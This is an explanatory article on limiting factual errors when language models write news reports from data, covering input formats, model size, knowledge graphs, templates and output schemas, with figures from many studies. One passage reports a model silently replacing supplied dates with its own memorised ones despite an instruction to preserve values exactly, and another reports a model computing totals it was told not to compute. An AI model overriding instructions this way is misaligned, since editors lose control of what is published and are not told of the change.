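| Wrong name | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Opinion without support in the data | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Misleading context | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Not checkable | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Llama used 8 to 12 figures to describe each quarter of a game, while Qwen used 5 or 6, so Llama had more chances to get one wrong. The prompt told both models not to calculate players' total points. Qwen followed this instruction better than Llama, which often calculated totals anyway. In one report from the unstructured log, Llama gave two Lakers players a combined 63 points when they had scored 77. In another case, it described a 10–0 run by a team that had been outscored 7–6 over the same stretch.

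A second annotator independently marked nine of the reports, and the two annotators' marks matched exactly in 80.3% of cases. Agreement was 96.4% for numbers but only 30.7% for opinions, partly because people differ on whether a phrase like "pivotal moment" needs support. The prompt had asked for an engaging story that conveyed why the key moments mattered, so the models were arguably meant to write some of those phrases.

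### Format or fields?

The first change, from the raw log to rows, involved much more than layout, so these results don't by themselves show that newsrooms should use JSON. Sundararajan and colleagues had to work out who did what in every play, and they replaced initials with full names. With the raw log, a model had to supply the first names. Qwen put Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood into a game between Cleveland and Houston, though neither man was playing in the league that season.

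Rows and JSON contain the same separated fields, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Switching from the raw log to rows removed 3.84 errors per 100 words for Llama and 3.12 for Qwen. Switching from rows to JSON removed another 1.04 and 0.78. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from preparing the fields.

An earlier study by the same group separates the two more clearly. In *Well structured input data helps LLMs*, Reiter describes a table of results from the 2014 US Senate elections. The data were already in JSON, but a single field held all the candidates, parties and percentages for one contest as a run of text. From this, a small Llama 2 model wrote generic information about the election. When the researchers gave each candidate, party and percentage its own field, still in JSON, the model summarised the result accurately. Such repairs cut errors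 by 52% in that model and by 76% in a larger version. For some reason, the models also left out more of the expected information after the repairs.

Two studies of other tasks point the same way:

- In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models judged whether published research reviews met the items on a reporting checklist. Average accuracy was between 78.7% and 79.7% whether the checklist came as Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text, and 45.2% when the models did not get the checklist at all.
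- *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compared four formats for AI agents that work from files and found no significant difference in overall accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, the best and worst formats were at most 5.4 percentage points apart. For open models the gap was between 9.8 and 20.1 points.

The gain from JSON in the basketball reports may therefore be partly due to the models, which were both open and from 2024. A newsroom that runs a small open model should try several formats. With a leading model, it can probably use whichever format its editors find easiest to read.

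*Input Matters* separated facts already in the log but did not add players' totals, so it did not test the effect of calculating figures in advance. Llama's addition errors suggest that supplying the totals would have helped, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Reiter points out that advice about prompts and models goes out of date within months, whereas the rules for organising a database, such as putting one value in each field, have hardly changed in decades. That seems right, and storing values in separate fields also lets a programmer test them and a template use them.

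### Telling the model to add nothing

The last step takes the least effort, and the evidence for it is weak. Kasner and Dušek told their models to take every fact from the data and add nothing. To get records that no model could have seen in training, they built a tool that downloads new ones from public sources, and used it between November 2023 and January 2024. The test covered weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and short descriptions of entities in Wikidata, with 100 records for each.

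Human annotators found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts from three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. GPT-3.5 did better but still made about two errors per text. The open models averaged more than eight errors per weather forecast, where the data was most complicated. The very short Wikidata records produced few contradictions (0.11 per text) and many more claims that nobody could check against the data (1.01 per text). The models seem to have padded their texts when they had little to report. Norfield's record is also short, so padding is the fault to expect there.

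These results are now out of date. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested newer models on the same records. GPT-4.1's average ranged from 0.12 errors per text for Wikidata to 1.05 for phones, with 0.76 for weather forecasts. GPT-5.1 marked the errors this time, so the comparison with 2024 is only rough, but on a sample of 240 texts its ranking of the systems agreed closely with that of human annotators. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was no longer a leading model when the study appeared.

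Telling a model more sternly to stick to the supplied facts may add very little. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine open models turned small sets of facts into sentences, with a prompt that told them to use only those facts. A second run added that they must treat the facts as authoritative and must not correct them, hedge or refuse. The average faithfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, worsened by only 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were word-for-word the same in both runs. Every run included the first instruction, so this result does not show that the first instruction is useless.

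An alternative is to show the model examples. In *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) describe a system they entered in a 2024 competition for generating text from data. The system draws on a collection of examples, each containing a set of facts and a text that a person wrote from them. It finds the examples whose facts are of the same kinds as the new ones and similar in number, and adds them to the prompt. For Norfield, the examples might be last quarter's records for three other manufacturers, each with the story an editor approved.

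This is a form of retrieval, but the system retrieves examples, not facts about the subject. It matches them by field name, so it needs no embeddings, and a developer can see why it picked each one.

Human judges scored the system highest on all four criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, it scored 5.89 for leaving nothing out, against 5.58 for the runner-up. The scores for adding nothing were closer, at 5.66 and 5.60, and the runner-up did better on records that the organisers had altered to contradict real facts. These scores are not enough to support the claim in the paper's subtitle that the method "substantially reduces hallucination". The competing systems also used different language models as well as different methods, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the examples. Jobanputra and Demberg themselves describe a "reliability gap" that even the best systems have not closed.

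Examples can also introduce errors. When Kasner and Dušek put a sample text in the prompt without its data, the models copied names from the sample into their own reports. A program that writes earnings stories could similarly copy the name of another company's chief executive from a sample story.

### Does a larger model help?

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, chose a title that suggests larger models invent more. Their results mostly show the reverse. They trained models of different sizes on five sets of data and fitted the curve

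$$F(x) = Ce^{\beta x} + D,$$

where *x* is the size of the model, *F* is its rate of inconsistency with the data, and *D* is the level that remains however large the model gets. Where the curve fitted well, β was between −1.8 and −0.6. A negative β means that inconsistency shrinks as models grow. They describe a rapid fall up to about three or four billion parameters and little change after that. With *x* in billions, even the slowest of these rates leaves only 9% of the removable part at four billion, because $e^{-0.6 \times 4} \approx 0.09$.

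An earlier paper by two of the same researchers gives more support to the idea that size does harm. In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) concluded that larger models "may sacrifice faithfulness". In the 2025 study, inconsistency also rose with size on two narrow datasets, about restaurants and video games, when the software looked for the most probable wording instead of sampling. This exception matters because people who generate text from data often choose that setting. But the models were old, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the output was scored only with automatic measures.

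Kochelka and colleagues tested much newer models in the same kind of setting, and faithfulness generally rose with size. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 3.49 out of 5. The two largest, with about 120 billion, scored 4.90 and 4.96. A 31-billion model scored 4.94, so most of the gain again came before the largest sizes. Song and colleagues found similar results for one family of models, Qwen3. As the models grew from 1.7 to 8 to 32 billion parameters, errors per text on weather forecasts fell from 6.10 to 3.37 to 2.53. On Wikidata, they fell from 0.74 to 0.27 and then rose to 0.45.

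Training for the task can matter more than size. Song and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on texts that a larger model had written from similar data. The trained model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on four of the five tasks. On weather it did much worse, with 4.47 errors per text compared with 0.76 for GPT-4.1.

So a very small model is a poor choice unless somebody has trained it for the job, and beyond a few tens of billions of parameters, size is not much of a guide. Published error rates are also unreliable. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, one LLM judge, Kimi K3, found unsupported information in less than 1% of the texts from the two largest models. Another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found it in 3% to 11% of the same texts, depending on the kind of input. Kimi's judgments agreed better with those of human annotators, so the lower figure is more credible. But each text covered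 at most nine facts, and a basketball game has more than 450 plays. To know its own error rate, a newsroom will have to check a sample of its stories by hand, and repeat this whenever it changes the model.

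## Knowledge graphs as the source of facts

The Norfield table describes only Norfield itself. A reporter may also want to know who owns the company, who runs it, and whether the owner's other companies had a bad quarter too. A knowledge graph stores facts in a form suited to such questions. It holds entities, such as people, companies and events, and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object.

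*Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) traces the idea of knowledge graphs back to at least 1973, though it became important only when Google and its competitors adopted it in the early 2010s. One public example is Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation runs and anyone can edit.

With an invented owner and chief executive, part of a graph about Norfield could look like this:

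```
Norfield Tools | subsidiary of | Ashby Group
Norfield Tools | chief executive | Ruth Calder
Norfield Tools | published | Norfield Q3 2026 results
Norfield Q3 2026 results | revenue | $412.0m
Norfield Q3 2026 results | revenue a year earlier | $448.0m
```

The results need their own entity because a triple can link only two things. "Norfield Tools | revenue | $412.0m" would be a valid triple, but it cannot include the quarter. Three months later the graph would hold a second revenue figure for Norfield, with no way to tell which quarter each figure covered.

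### What a graph adds to a table, and what it loses

The graph stores Ashby Group as an entity rather than as text in a table cell, so software can follow its links to other subsidiaries and their results. A story could then report that three of Ashby's four toolmakers had lower sales than a year earlier, a fact that no single company's record contains.

Each entity also has its own identifier. "Norfield" and "Norfield Tools Inc." can both lead to the same company, while a town called Norfield has a different identifier. In a spreadsheet, two spellings of a name look like two companies.

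A graph can also record the source of each fact. Wikidata's editors can attach named values, such as a source or a start date, to any entity or link. A table can do the same with extra columns, but these soon become unwieldy when every cell needs its own source and date.

Much of this is lost when software reduces the graph to plain triples for a prompt, as researchers did in most of the experiments below. The triple about Ruth Calder does not show when she took the job or whether she still has it. Axelsson and Skantze did not count an unexpected tense as an error, because their prompt had not given the model the current date. But whether someone is or was chief executive may be the main point of a news story.

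Degree is also hard to express. The relation "subsidiary of" is the same whether Ashby owns 51% of Norfield or all of it, and a plain triple has no place for "partly" or "probably". A graph can hold conflicting figures along with their sources, such as revenue of $412.0m from Norfield's statement and $421.0m from a data provider. Without the sources, the model receives two incompatible figures and no reason to prefer either, so someone has to resolve the conflict during validation or keep the sources attached.

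### From a request to a paragraph

Suppose an editor asks for a short report on the company Norfield's quarterly results that mentions its owner. Software first has to match the name "Norfield" to an entity in the knowledge graph. If it picks the town of Norfield, or a housebuilder with a similar name, the story will be about the wrong thing even if every later step works correctly. For a fixed list of companies, an editor can avoid this problem by choosing each company's identifier once, by hand.

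The software then fetches only the relevant part of the graph, because the number of facts grows quickly with distance from the starting entity. If every entity had 20 links, one step from Norfield would yield 20 facts and a second step up to 400 more. For an earnings story, a programmer can list the relations to follow, such as results, owner and chief executive. For less predictable requests, the software can rank triples by how close they are in meaning to the request, as in RAG, which carries the same risks.

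Selecting part of a knowledge graph before a language model answers a question about it seems to reduce invented facts. *G-Retriever* (2024) describes a system that does this. The researchers told the model to list the entities and links behind its answers, then checked by hand whether the ones in 100 answers existed. The system referred to far fewer invented entities and links than a baseline did. But the baseline received the whole graph as a numerical encoding, because the graph's text would not fit in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving the model less of the graph.

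The next step is to order the triples. In "Norfield Tools is a subsidiary of Ashby Group. Its revenue was $412.0m", a reader could take "its" to mean either company. Stating the revenue before the owner removes the ambiguity. Some systems handle ordering as a separate step. The winner of a 2020 competition on WebNLG, a collection of small graphs paired with human-written texts, first turned the triples into a plan, then used a second model to write the text from it.

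A template for each relation can handle the wording, for example "{subject} is a subsidiary of {object}". Five triples then become five short, accurate and rather clumsy sentences. A language model can merge them:

> Norfield Tools, a subsidiary of Ashby Group, reported third-quarter revenue of $412.0m, compared with $448.0m a year earlier.

The names of the relations matter because they can leave the direction unclear. In pilot tests, Axelsson and Skantze found that ChatGPT and human annotators often confused the direction of "mother", "father", "child" and "godparent". For example, "A | mother | B" could mean that A is B's mother or that B is A's. The researchers changed the labels to forms such as "has mother". "Parent" is ambiguous in the same way in a business graph, so the Norfield triples use "subsidiary of".

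Prompts matter too. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025) on reducing hallucination in this task, which found that GPT-4o did significantly better on the WebNLG graphs with detailed prompts. Priyanka and colleagues wrote their own detailed prompt after looking at the mistakes models made with a simple one, and added examples of graphs with finished texts. Scores rose with up to three examples and fell with more, but they measure similarity to human-written texts, not the number of false statements.

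### Reversed, missing and invented facts

Kochelka and colleagues give examples of the typical errors from their experiment on Czech and Slovak facts. They deliberately falsified some of the triples, so a sentence could be faithful to them and still be absurd. The table gives the facts in English.

| Error | Triple supplied | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Rákosníček, voiced by, Ferdinand d'Este | Rákosníček is the voice of Ferdinand d'Este |
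| Omission | National Theatre in Prague, foundation stone laid, 1 January 1868 | The foundation stone was laid on that date (no mention of the theatre) |
| Wrong entity | Slovakia, number of ministries, 15 | Slovenia has 15 ministries |
| Wrong relation | Ľubomír Lisý, field, neurology | Ľubomír Lisý is a neurologist |
| Addition from memory | Austria, short name, PIENAP | Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe |

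The neurologist is a borderline case, like the hail in the Galician forecast. Most people whose field is neurology are neurologists, but a biochemist who studies the brain might not be. Priyanka and colleagues found models making similar substitutions, such as "official language" for "language" and "county seat" for "largest city". A county's largest city is often not its seat, so the second substitution can easily put a false statement into a local news story.

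To see which errors remain common, one of these researchers checked two systems' texts for the same 110 WebNLG graphs, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. One system was T5-large, an older model that they had trained on WebNLG examples. The other was Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent open model with 550 billion parameters, which they prompted without further training. They found unfaithful statements in 14 of T5's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance.

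The models made different kinds of error, however. T5 garbled names and reversed or replaced relations, and it left out at least one triple in 11 texts. Nemotron left out a triple once, and its nine unfaithful texts all contained plausible additions but no contradictions.

Two LLM judges used for automatic checking were weakest on additions, the only kind of unfaithfulness that the newer model produced. They flagged only one of the 12 texts with additions (9 from Nemotron and 3 from T5). By contrast, they recognised almost all of T5's contradictions and garbled names, and one of them caught 10 of the 11 texts with omissions. These results are tentative because the numbers are small and the person reviewing the disputes could see the judges' explanations. For Norfield, the judges might catch "Norfield owns Ashby Group" but miss the added phrase "the family-run toolmaker".

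Errors became more common as the input graphs grew. According to one judge, the share of T5's texts with an unfaithful statement rose from 8% for graphs of one or two triples to 26% for graphs of four or more, and the share with an omission rose from 3% to 27%. The prompted models' errors rose more slowly. WebNLG's graphs stop at seven triples, whereas a company profile could easily need 50. Priyanka and colleagues expect all these errors to become more common at that size, but nobody has yet built a good test for it.

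Models may add information that isn't in the graph partly because they are trained on texts that do the same. In the TEKGEN dataset, the average text mentions 0.84 entities and 0.92 relations that its graph does not contain. Priyanka and colleagues chose another dataset, WebNLG, partly because its texts stick to its graphs.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of training models on WebNLG's cleaner pairs, which number about 40,000. Training cut a 32-billion-parameter model's errors per text from 0.45 to 0.09 on Wikidata descriptions and from 0.63 to 0.02 on ice hockey reports, but raised them from 0.49 to 0.65 on phone descriptions. The smallest model's errors halved on Wikidata but rose from 6.10 to 16.66 on weather forecasts. Training on small graphs therefore helps with some kinds of data and hurts with others. Input size probably plays a part, since the Wikidata records averaged 122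 tokens and the weather records 3,294.

Human annotators in the same study marked errors in texts generated from 12 inputs per subject, chosen to cover different kinds of error. They found 0.44 errors per text in the large model's Wikidata descriptions, compared with 1.11 in the small untrained model's. The weather forecasts had 0.78 errors per text for the large model and 3.89 for the small one. The three annotators agreed well on which systems made more errors, but hardly at all on which statements were misleading (0.03 for individual texts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One example in the instructions for the LLM judges was "used to be" applied to a living actor, which is another case of the missing-dates problem.

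### When the supplied facts contradict the model's memory

Some of what a model learned in training will contradict the facts in its prompt. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between pieces of context, such as two retrieved documents, and from conflicts within the model's memory, where the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

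News is prone to context-memory conflict because it reports changes. If Ruth Calder took over at Norfield last month, the articles about its leadership in the model's training data name her predecessor. The model may then write that name instead of the one in the graph.

Estimates of how often models keep to a memorised answer when the text they are given contradicts it vary widely, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage and found that models kept to the memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent, coherent evidence against what they had memorised, and the models followed the evidence 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The quantity of evidence also matters. In a third experiment, memorised answers fell below 3.6%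 when the prompt contained 50 to 100 passages.

A bare triple provides very little evidence, so a model might often rely on its memory instead, but the task also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the underlying knowledge constant and varied the task. Conflict between a model's memory and the information it was given had little effect on tasks that need little knowledge, but substantially harmed performance on tasks that need a lot. Putting a triple into words needs very little knowledge, so these results suggest that memory should seldom interfere.

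Kochelka and colleagues tested almost exactly that. They took questions and answers about local matters, which native speakers had written from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages, and turned them into sets of one to nine triples. For most sets they also made a counterfactual version, which swapped details such as people, places and dates for others of the same type, so that a battle might get the wrong year, and a fictional version, which used invented names. Nine open models then wrote up each set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, producing 11,388 texts per model.

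These are the average faithfulness scores, out of 5, that the LLM judge Kimi K3 gave the texts for the 912 sets that existed in all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (about 120 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, counterfactual facts lowered scores by 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. Language had a much larger effect. Across all inputs, texts in English averaged 4.87 and those in Upper Sorbian 3.46, a gap that arose mostly because small models answered in the wrong language or copied the triples.

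This result may reflect how obscure the facts were, since the models may have had no memory of them to get in the way. When the researchers asked the models to sort the inputs into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the best was right 54% of the time and the worst 33%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers therefore also grouped the texts by how the model itself had labelled the inputs. Large models scored 4.94 on inputs they had labelled factual and 4.92 on those they had labelled counterfactual. Medium models did slightly better on inputs they had labelled counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72). Only the small models did clearly worse on them (3.44 against 3.88).

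This average includes a few bad cases, though. The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620. Given a triple that dated it to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Both corrections are sensible, but in a newsroom the program would have replaced a value from the record without telling anyone. If the record named a new chief executive, the same behaviour would put the wrong name in the story.

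Developers may not be able to switch this behaviour off reliably by adjusting a single component of the model. Some researchers have looked for the components, called attention heads, that favour either the prompt or the memory, but *Memory vs. Context?* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which such heads swapped roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict between the two.

### How the choice of judge changed the result

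Kochelka and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, score the same texts. Its scores showed a counterfactual penalty of 0.177 points, between three and four times as large as the first judge's. If they had used only the second judge, they could have published a clear finding that models resist facts they treat as false.

DeepSeek came within one point of the human score 81% of the time on the 540 texts that the researchers had scored by hand to tune its instructions. On 108 new texts, however, its agreement with people fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71.

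Even Kimi favoured factual texts, scoring them 0.35 points above the human scores, compared with 0.16 points for counterfactual ones. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty it reported, so the real penalty could be zero. Sun and colleagues had warned that a judge's own memory may bias its scores. It is less clear that this explains the bias here, because when Kochelka and colleagues had the two judges identify the counterfactual sentences, both did badly. Kimi labelled 44% of the factual sentences counterfactual, and DeepSeek labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones factual.

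Axelsson and Skantze introduced the comparison of factual, fictional and counterfactual triples in 2023, when they tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They drew 70 graphs of seven triples each from Wikidata, made a fictional and a counterfactual version of each graph, and checked all 210 generated texts themselves after paid annotators agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance.

| Version | Texts with added information (of 70) | Triples contradicted (of 490) | Triples left out (of 490) |
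|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Fictional | 9 | 9 | 13 |

Axelsson and Skantze report a rate of added information of "around 10-15%", and the rate across all 210 texts is 14.8%. The model repeatedly added that a person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, a stock phrase from obituaries. The rate did not differ significantly between versions. False facts also did not lead the model to contradict its input more often. If anything, it contradicted true facts more often and left out more of the invented ones.

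Additions have probably become rarer since then. Nemotron's rate was 8% (9 in 110), but its graphs were mostly smaller, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Kimi's figure for Kochelka and colleagues' largest models is less than 1%, but this may be too low, since the different models that Priyanka and colleagues used as judges missed almost all the additions.

A model that follows its triples this closely will also follow wrong ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible false information. If nobody has updated the graph since Ruth Calder took over, the story will name her predecessor, and a newsroom can't count on the model to flag the error.

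## Templates and fixed section types

Putting a record in the prompt gives a model the right facts, but the model can still write anything around them. A newsroom can also restrict the form of the report. These are the main ways to do it, from the tightest control to the loosest:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code fills slots in a template | Every word comes from the template or the record | Errors in the record, and cases that nobody foresaw |
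| A model writes rules once, and code runs them | The same data always give the same text, and a programmer can find the rule behind it | Mistakes in the rules |
| A fixed list of sections, each with permitted fields | Which sections appear, and which fields the model receives for each | What the model writes in a section |
| Output forced into a schema | The names, types and permitted values of the fields | Whether the values are right |
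| An instruction not to invent | Nothing | Everything |

### Slots filled by code

The Associated Press still uses the most restrictive method. Its *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) is eight sentences long and follows the wording of the 2015 FedEx story almost phrase for phrase. The story's outlook contains only forecasts for the quarter and the year, both attributed to Netflix.

The wording is rigid. Netflix forecast a single figure for next-quarter revenue, but the story describes it as "in the range of $12.86 billion", presumably because the template was written for two figures. The story also describes revenue of $12.56 billion as failing to meet analysts' forecasts of $12.57 billion, a shortfall of about 0.1%.

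A template cannot guarantee that the figures it compares are comparable. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, AP's 2015 story about Netflix after its stock split compared a profit of 6 cents per share with a forecast of 32 cents. That forecast was for shares before the split. Analysts had expected 4 cents per share after the split, so Netflix beat their forecast.

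The 71% fall that AP reported in the share price had the same cause, a stock split for which nobody had written a rule. Each old share had become seven new ones. According to Business Insider's *Humans*, the old shares had traded at around $700 and the new ones at about $98. Seven times the remaining 29% is 203%, so an investor's holding had doubled since the start of the year.

Serious errors like this seem to have been uncommon. Lou Ferrara, a former AP vice president, told the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, that automation had cut the error rate in earnings stories from about 7% to about 1%. At 3,000 stories a quarter, AP's own estimate would still leave about 30 with errors. A web search for corrections to such stories turned up thousands of results, mostly for small mistakes such as where a company is based, though many were probably copies of the same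 story on different sites.

### Rules that a model writes once

Writing templates by hand takes a lot of work, and a language model can do some of it. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had Llama 3 70B write a program that afterwards produces text without any language model. They used the graphs and texts of WebNLG. For each combination of relations that the program could not yet handle, the model received the triples and the text, and wrote a few lines of Python to produce one from the other. For Norfield and its owner, a rule might look like this:

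```
def owner_and_revenue(company, owner, quarter, revenue):
    return (f"{company}, a subsidiary of {owner}, "
            f"reported {quarter} revenue of {revenue}.")
```

The researchers ran each new rule and kept it if its output was within five single-character changes of the human text. Otherwise, the model could correct the rule twice and then start over once. This process produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours. If the program has no rule for a combination, it splits the triples into smaller groups that it has rules for. As a last resort, it prints the subject, relation and object in a row.

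Annotators then checked texts for 75 graphs. They found a major hallucination, meaning a fact without support in the data, in 13% of the program's texts. This compares with 33% for BART, an older neural model trained on the same data, and 7% for Llama 3 when it was simply prompted to write the texts itself. The program and Llama 3 differed by only about five texts, which could be due to chance.

Code can hallucinate too, because the model wrote its rules from sample texts, some of which it had also written, and an unsupported phrase in a sample can end up in a rule. If the sample described Norfield as "the family-run toolmaker", the rule might print those words for every company. The researchers' test would not catch this, because it compares the rule's output with the same sample. It would also accept "rose" in place of "fell", because the swap changes only four letters.

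The advantage of rules is that people can find and fix the mistakes. The researchers gave a programmer five faulty texts, which took an average of three minutes each to fix. All five were then correct, and the automatic scores for the rest did not drop. The program also wrote all the test texts in 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the prompted model took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card.

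### Accuracy and dull prose

*Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) compared 15 systems on WebNLG graphs. Annotators marked omissions, additions and repetitions in 30 texts from each system. The three systems based on rules or templates averaged 32 errors. Ten neural systems trained for the task averaged 43, and two prompted language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, averaged 48. The counts look high partly because one omitted triple could count as three errors.

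The rule-based systems had less of an advantage than these averages suggest. Two weak neural systems made 86 and 64 errors, while the other eight averaged 35. A neural system was the most accurate of all 15, with 25 errors. Only one person annotated each text, and both language models are long out of date. More than half of the rule-based systems' errors were additions (52 of 96), so text with fixed wording can also go beyond the data.

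The rule-based systems were less fluent than most of the neural ones. People had rated 13 of these systems for fluency in the 2020 WebNLG competition. The three rule-based systems scored between 78 and 82 out of 100, and eight of the ten neural systems scored higher than all three, with a top score of 91. The Tow Center similarly called an automated AP story on Apple "a bit technical and boring", though the story contained all the facts an investor would look for.

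Some of the dullness was AP's choice. According to Nieman Reports, other Wordsmith customers included the main factors behind a trend, such as the best-performing stocks in a portfolio. AP left this analysis to people. Its staff always did extra reporting on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220.

That seems a sensible division of labour for company results. Most readers of a story about Norfield want the numbers, and a wrong profit figure does more harm than dull prose. People read match reports partly for pleasure and often already know the score, so a newsroom has more reason to let a model write them and to pay somebody to check them.

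### A specification for the Norfield report

A fixed list of sections is a compromise. The newsroom decides what the report covers, and the model chooses the wording. Each section type has a purpose and a list of the fields it may use. For Norfield, the specification could be:

```
section: Headline figures
  purpose: give this quarter's results
  fields:  company, period, revenue, net profit
  needs:   all four (otherwise publish no story)

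section: Comparison
  purpose: compare the results with a year earlier
  fields:  revenue, revenue a year earlier, change in revenue,
           net profit, net profit a year earlier,
           change in net profit
  needs:   all six

section: Company statement
  purpose: report the company's comments on the results
  fields:  quotation, speaker, speaker's job, date
  needs:   quotation, speaker

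section: Outlook
  purpose: report the company's own forecast
  fields:  company forecast for next-quarter revenue
  needs:   company forecast
  wording: attribute the forecast to the company

rule: if a needed field is empty, drop the section and its heading
```

Ordinary code should apply the last rule before the model receives anything. The Norfield record contains no quotation, so the code drops the company statement and asks for the other three sections. The result might be:

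> Norfield Tools reported third-quarter revenue of $412.0m and net profit of $20.6m. Revenue fell 8.0% from $448.0m a year earlier. Net profit fell 34.4% from $31.4m. The company expects revenue of $400m to $420m next quarter.

AP's earnings stories worked in a similar way. Zacks did not always have a company's forecast when it first sent its data, so the first version of a story could lack the sentence about the forecast. When the forecast arrived, Wordsmith rewrote the story to include it.

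Dropping a section can hide news. If Norfield usually gives a forecast but declined to this time, readers should know. The record therefore has to distinguish "the company gave no forecast" from "nobody has entered one". *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract fields from documents, similarly distinguishes a field that is explicitly empty from one that is absent from the output. Only an explicitly empty field would support the sentence "Norfield gave no forecast".

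The specification controls which fields the model receives, but not what it does with them. The model could still write in the comparison section that revenue fell "as cautious customers held back", even if no field gives a cause. If code calls the model separately for each section, the model cannot confuse next quarter's forecast with this quarter's revenue, because it never receives both. But it also cannot compare them, and every section may begin with "Norfield Tools", so a person or another program has to join the sections.

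*Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of divided writing on sports reports. The system starts with all the tables for a match. GPT-4o-mini plans how to divide them by choosing from a short list of operations, such as selecting a table, filtering rows, sorting or counting, and Python code carries out the operations. The process repeats on the smaller tables until each branch reaches a writing step or a depth of five. The model then writes a short text about each small table and merges these texts into a report.

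In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the share of facts in the reports that matched the data. The other columns show how many facts per report contradicted the data tables, as counted by three annotators. "Reasoning prompt" is a single prompt that tells the model to work step by step.

| Sport | Match: plain prompt | Match: Tree-of-Text | Contradictions: reasoning prompt | Contradictions: Tree-of-Text | Contradictions: human reports |
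|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badminton | 82.7% | 95.8% | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Basketball | 94.1% | 95.1% | 2.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Baseball | 87.7% | 87.0% | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The annotators found fewer contradictions with Tree-of-Text in all three sports, but the automatic measure improved clearly only for badminton. The badminton test set had nine matches, and the language model that extracted facts for scoring made some errors. Chiang and colleagues suggest that one set of settings did not suit the more varied basketball and baseball data. Annotators rated the merged reports as coherent but wordy. A badminton report took about four times as long to generate as one from a plain prompt and cost nearly seven times as much, though still less than a cent.

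### How a schema constrains the output

A schema is a machine-readable description of a form that lists the fields, the type of each value and, for some fields, the only values allowed. Software can force a model's output to fit a schema. OpenAI announced such a feature in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024). Its earlier "JSON mode" helped models produce valid JSON but did not guarantee that the output would contain particular fields.

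The software can enforce the schema while the model writes. At each step, it rules out all the possible next tokens that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one. If *A* is the set of tokens that the schema allows next, the new probability of a token *x* in *A* is

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} p(y)}.$$

Suppose the schema for the Norfield story has a field for the main reason revenue changed, with three allowed values. The record gives no reason, and without the schema the model would nearly always answer "not stated". With invented probabilities, and treating each answer as a single token, the calculation looks like this:

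| Answer | Without the schema | With the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 90% | not allowed |
| Weak demand | 6% | 60% |
| Strong dollar | 3% | 30% |
| Lost contracts | 1% | 10% |

The output is now certain to be valid but unsupported. Nothing in the calculation checks the answer against the record, so a valid form is no evidence that its contents are true. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* warns that outputs can still contain mistakes, and that trying to fit the schema "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI's rules make every field required, but a developer can allow the value "null", meaning empty.

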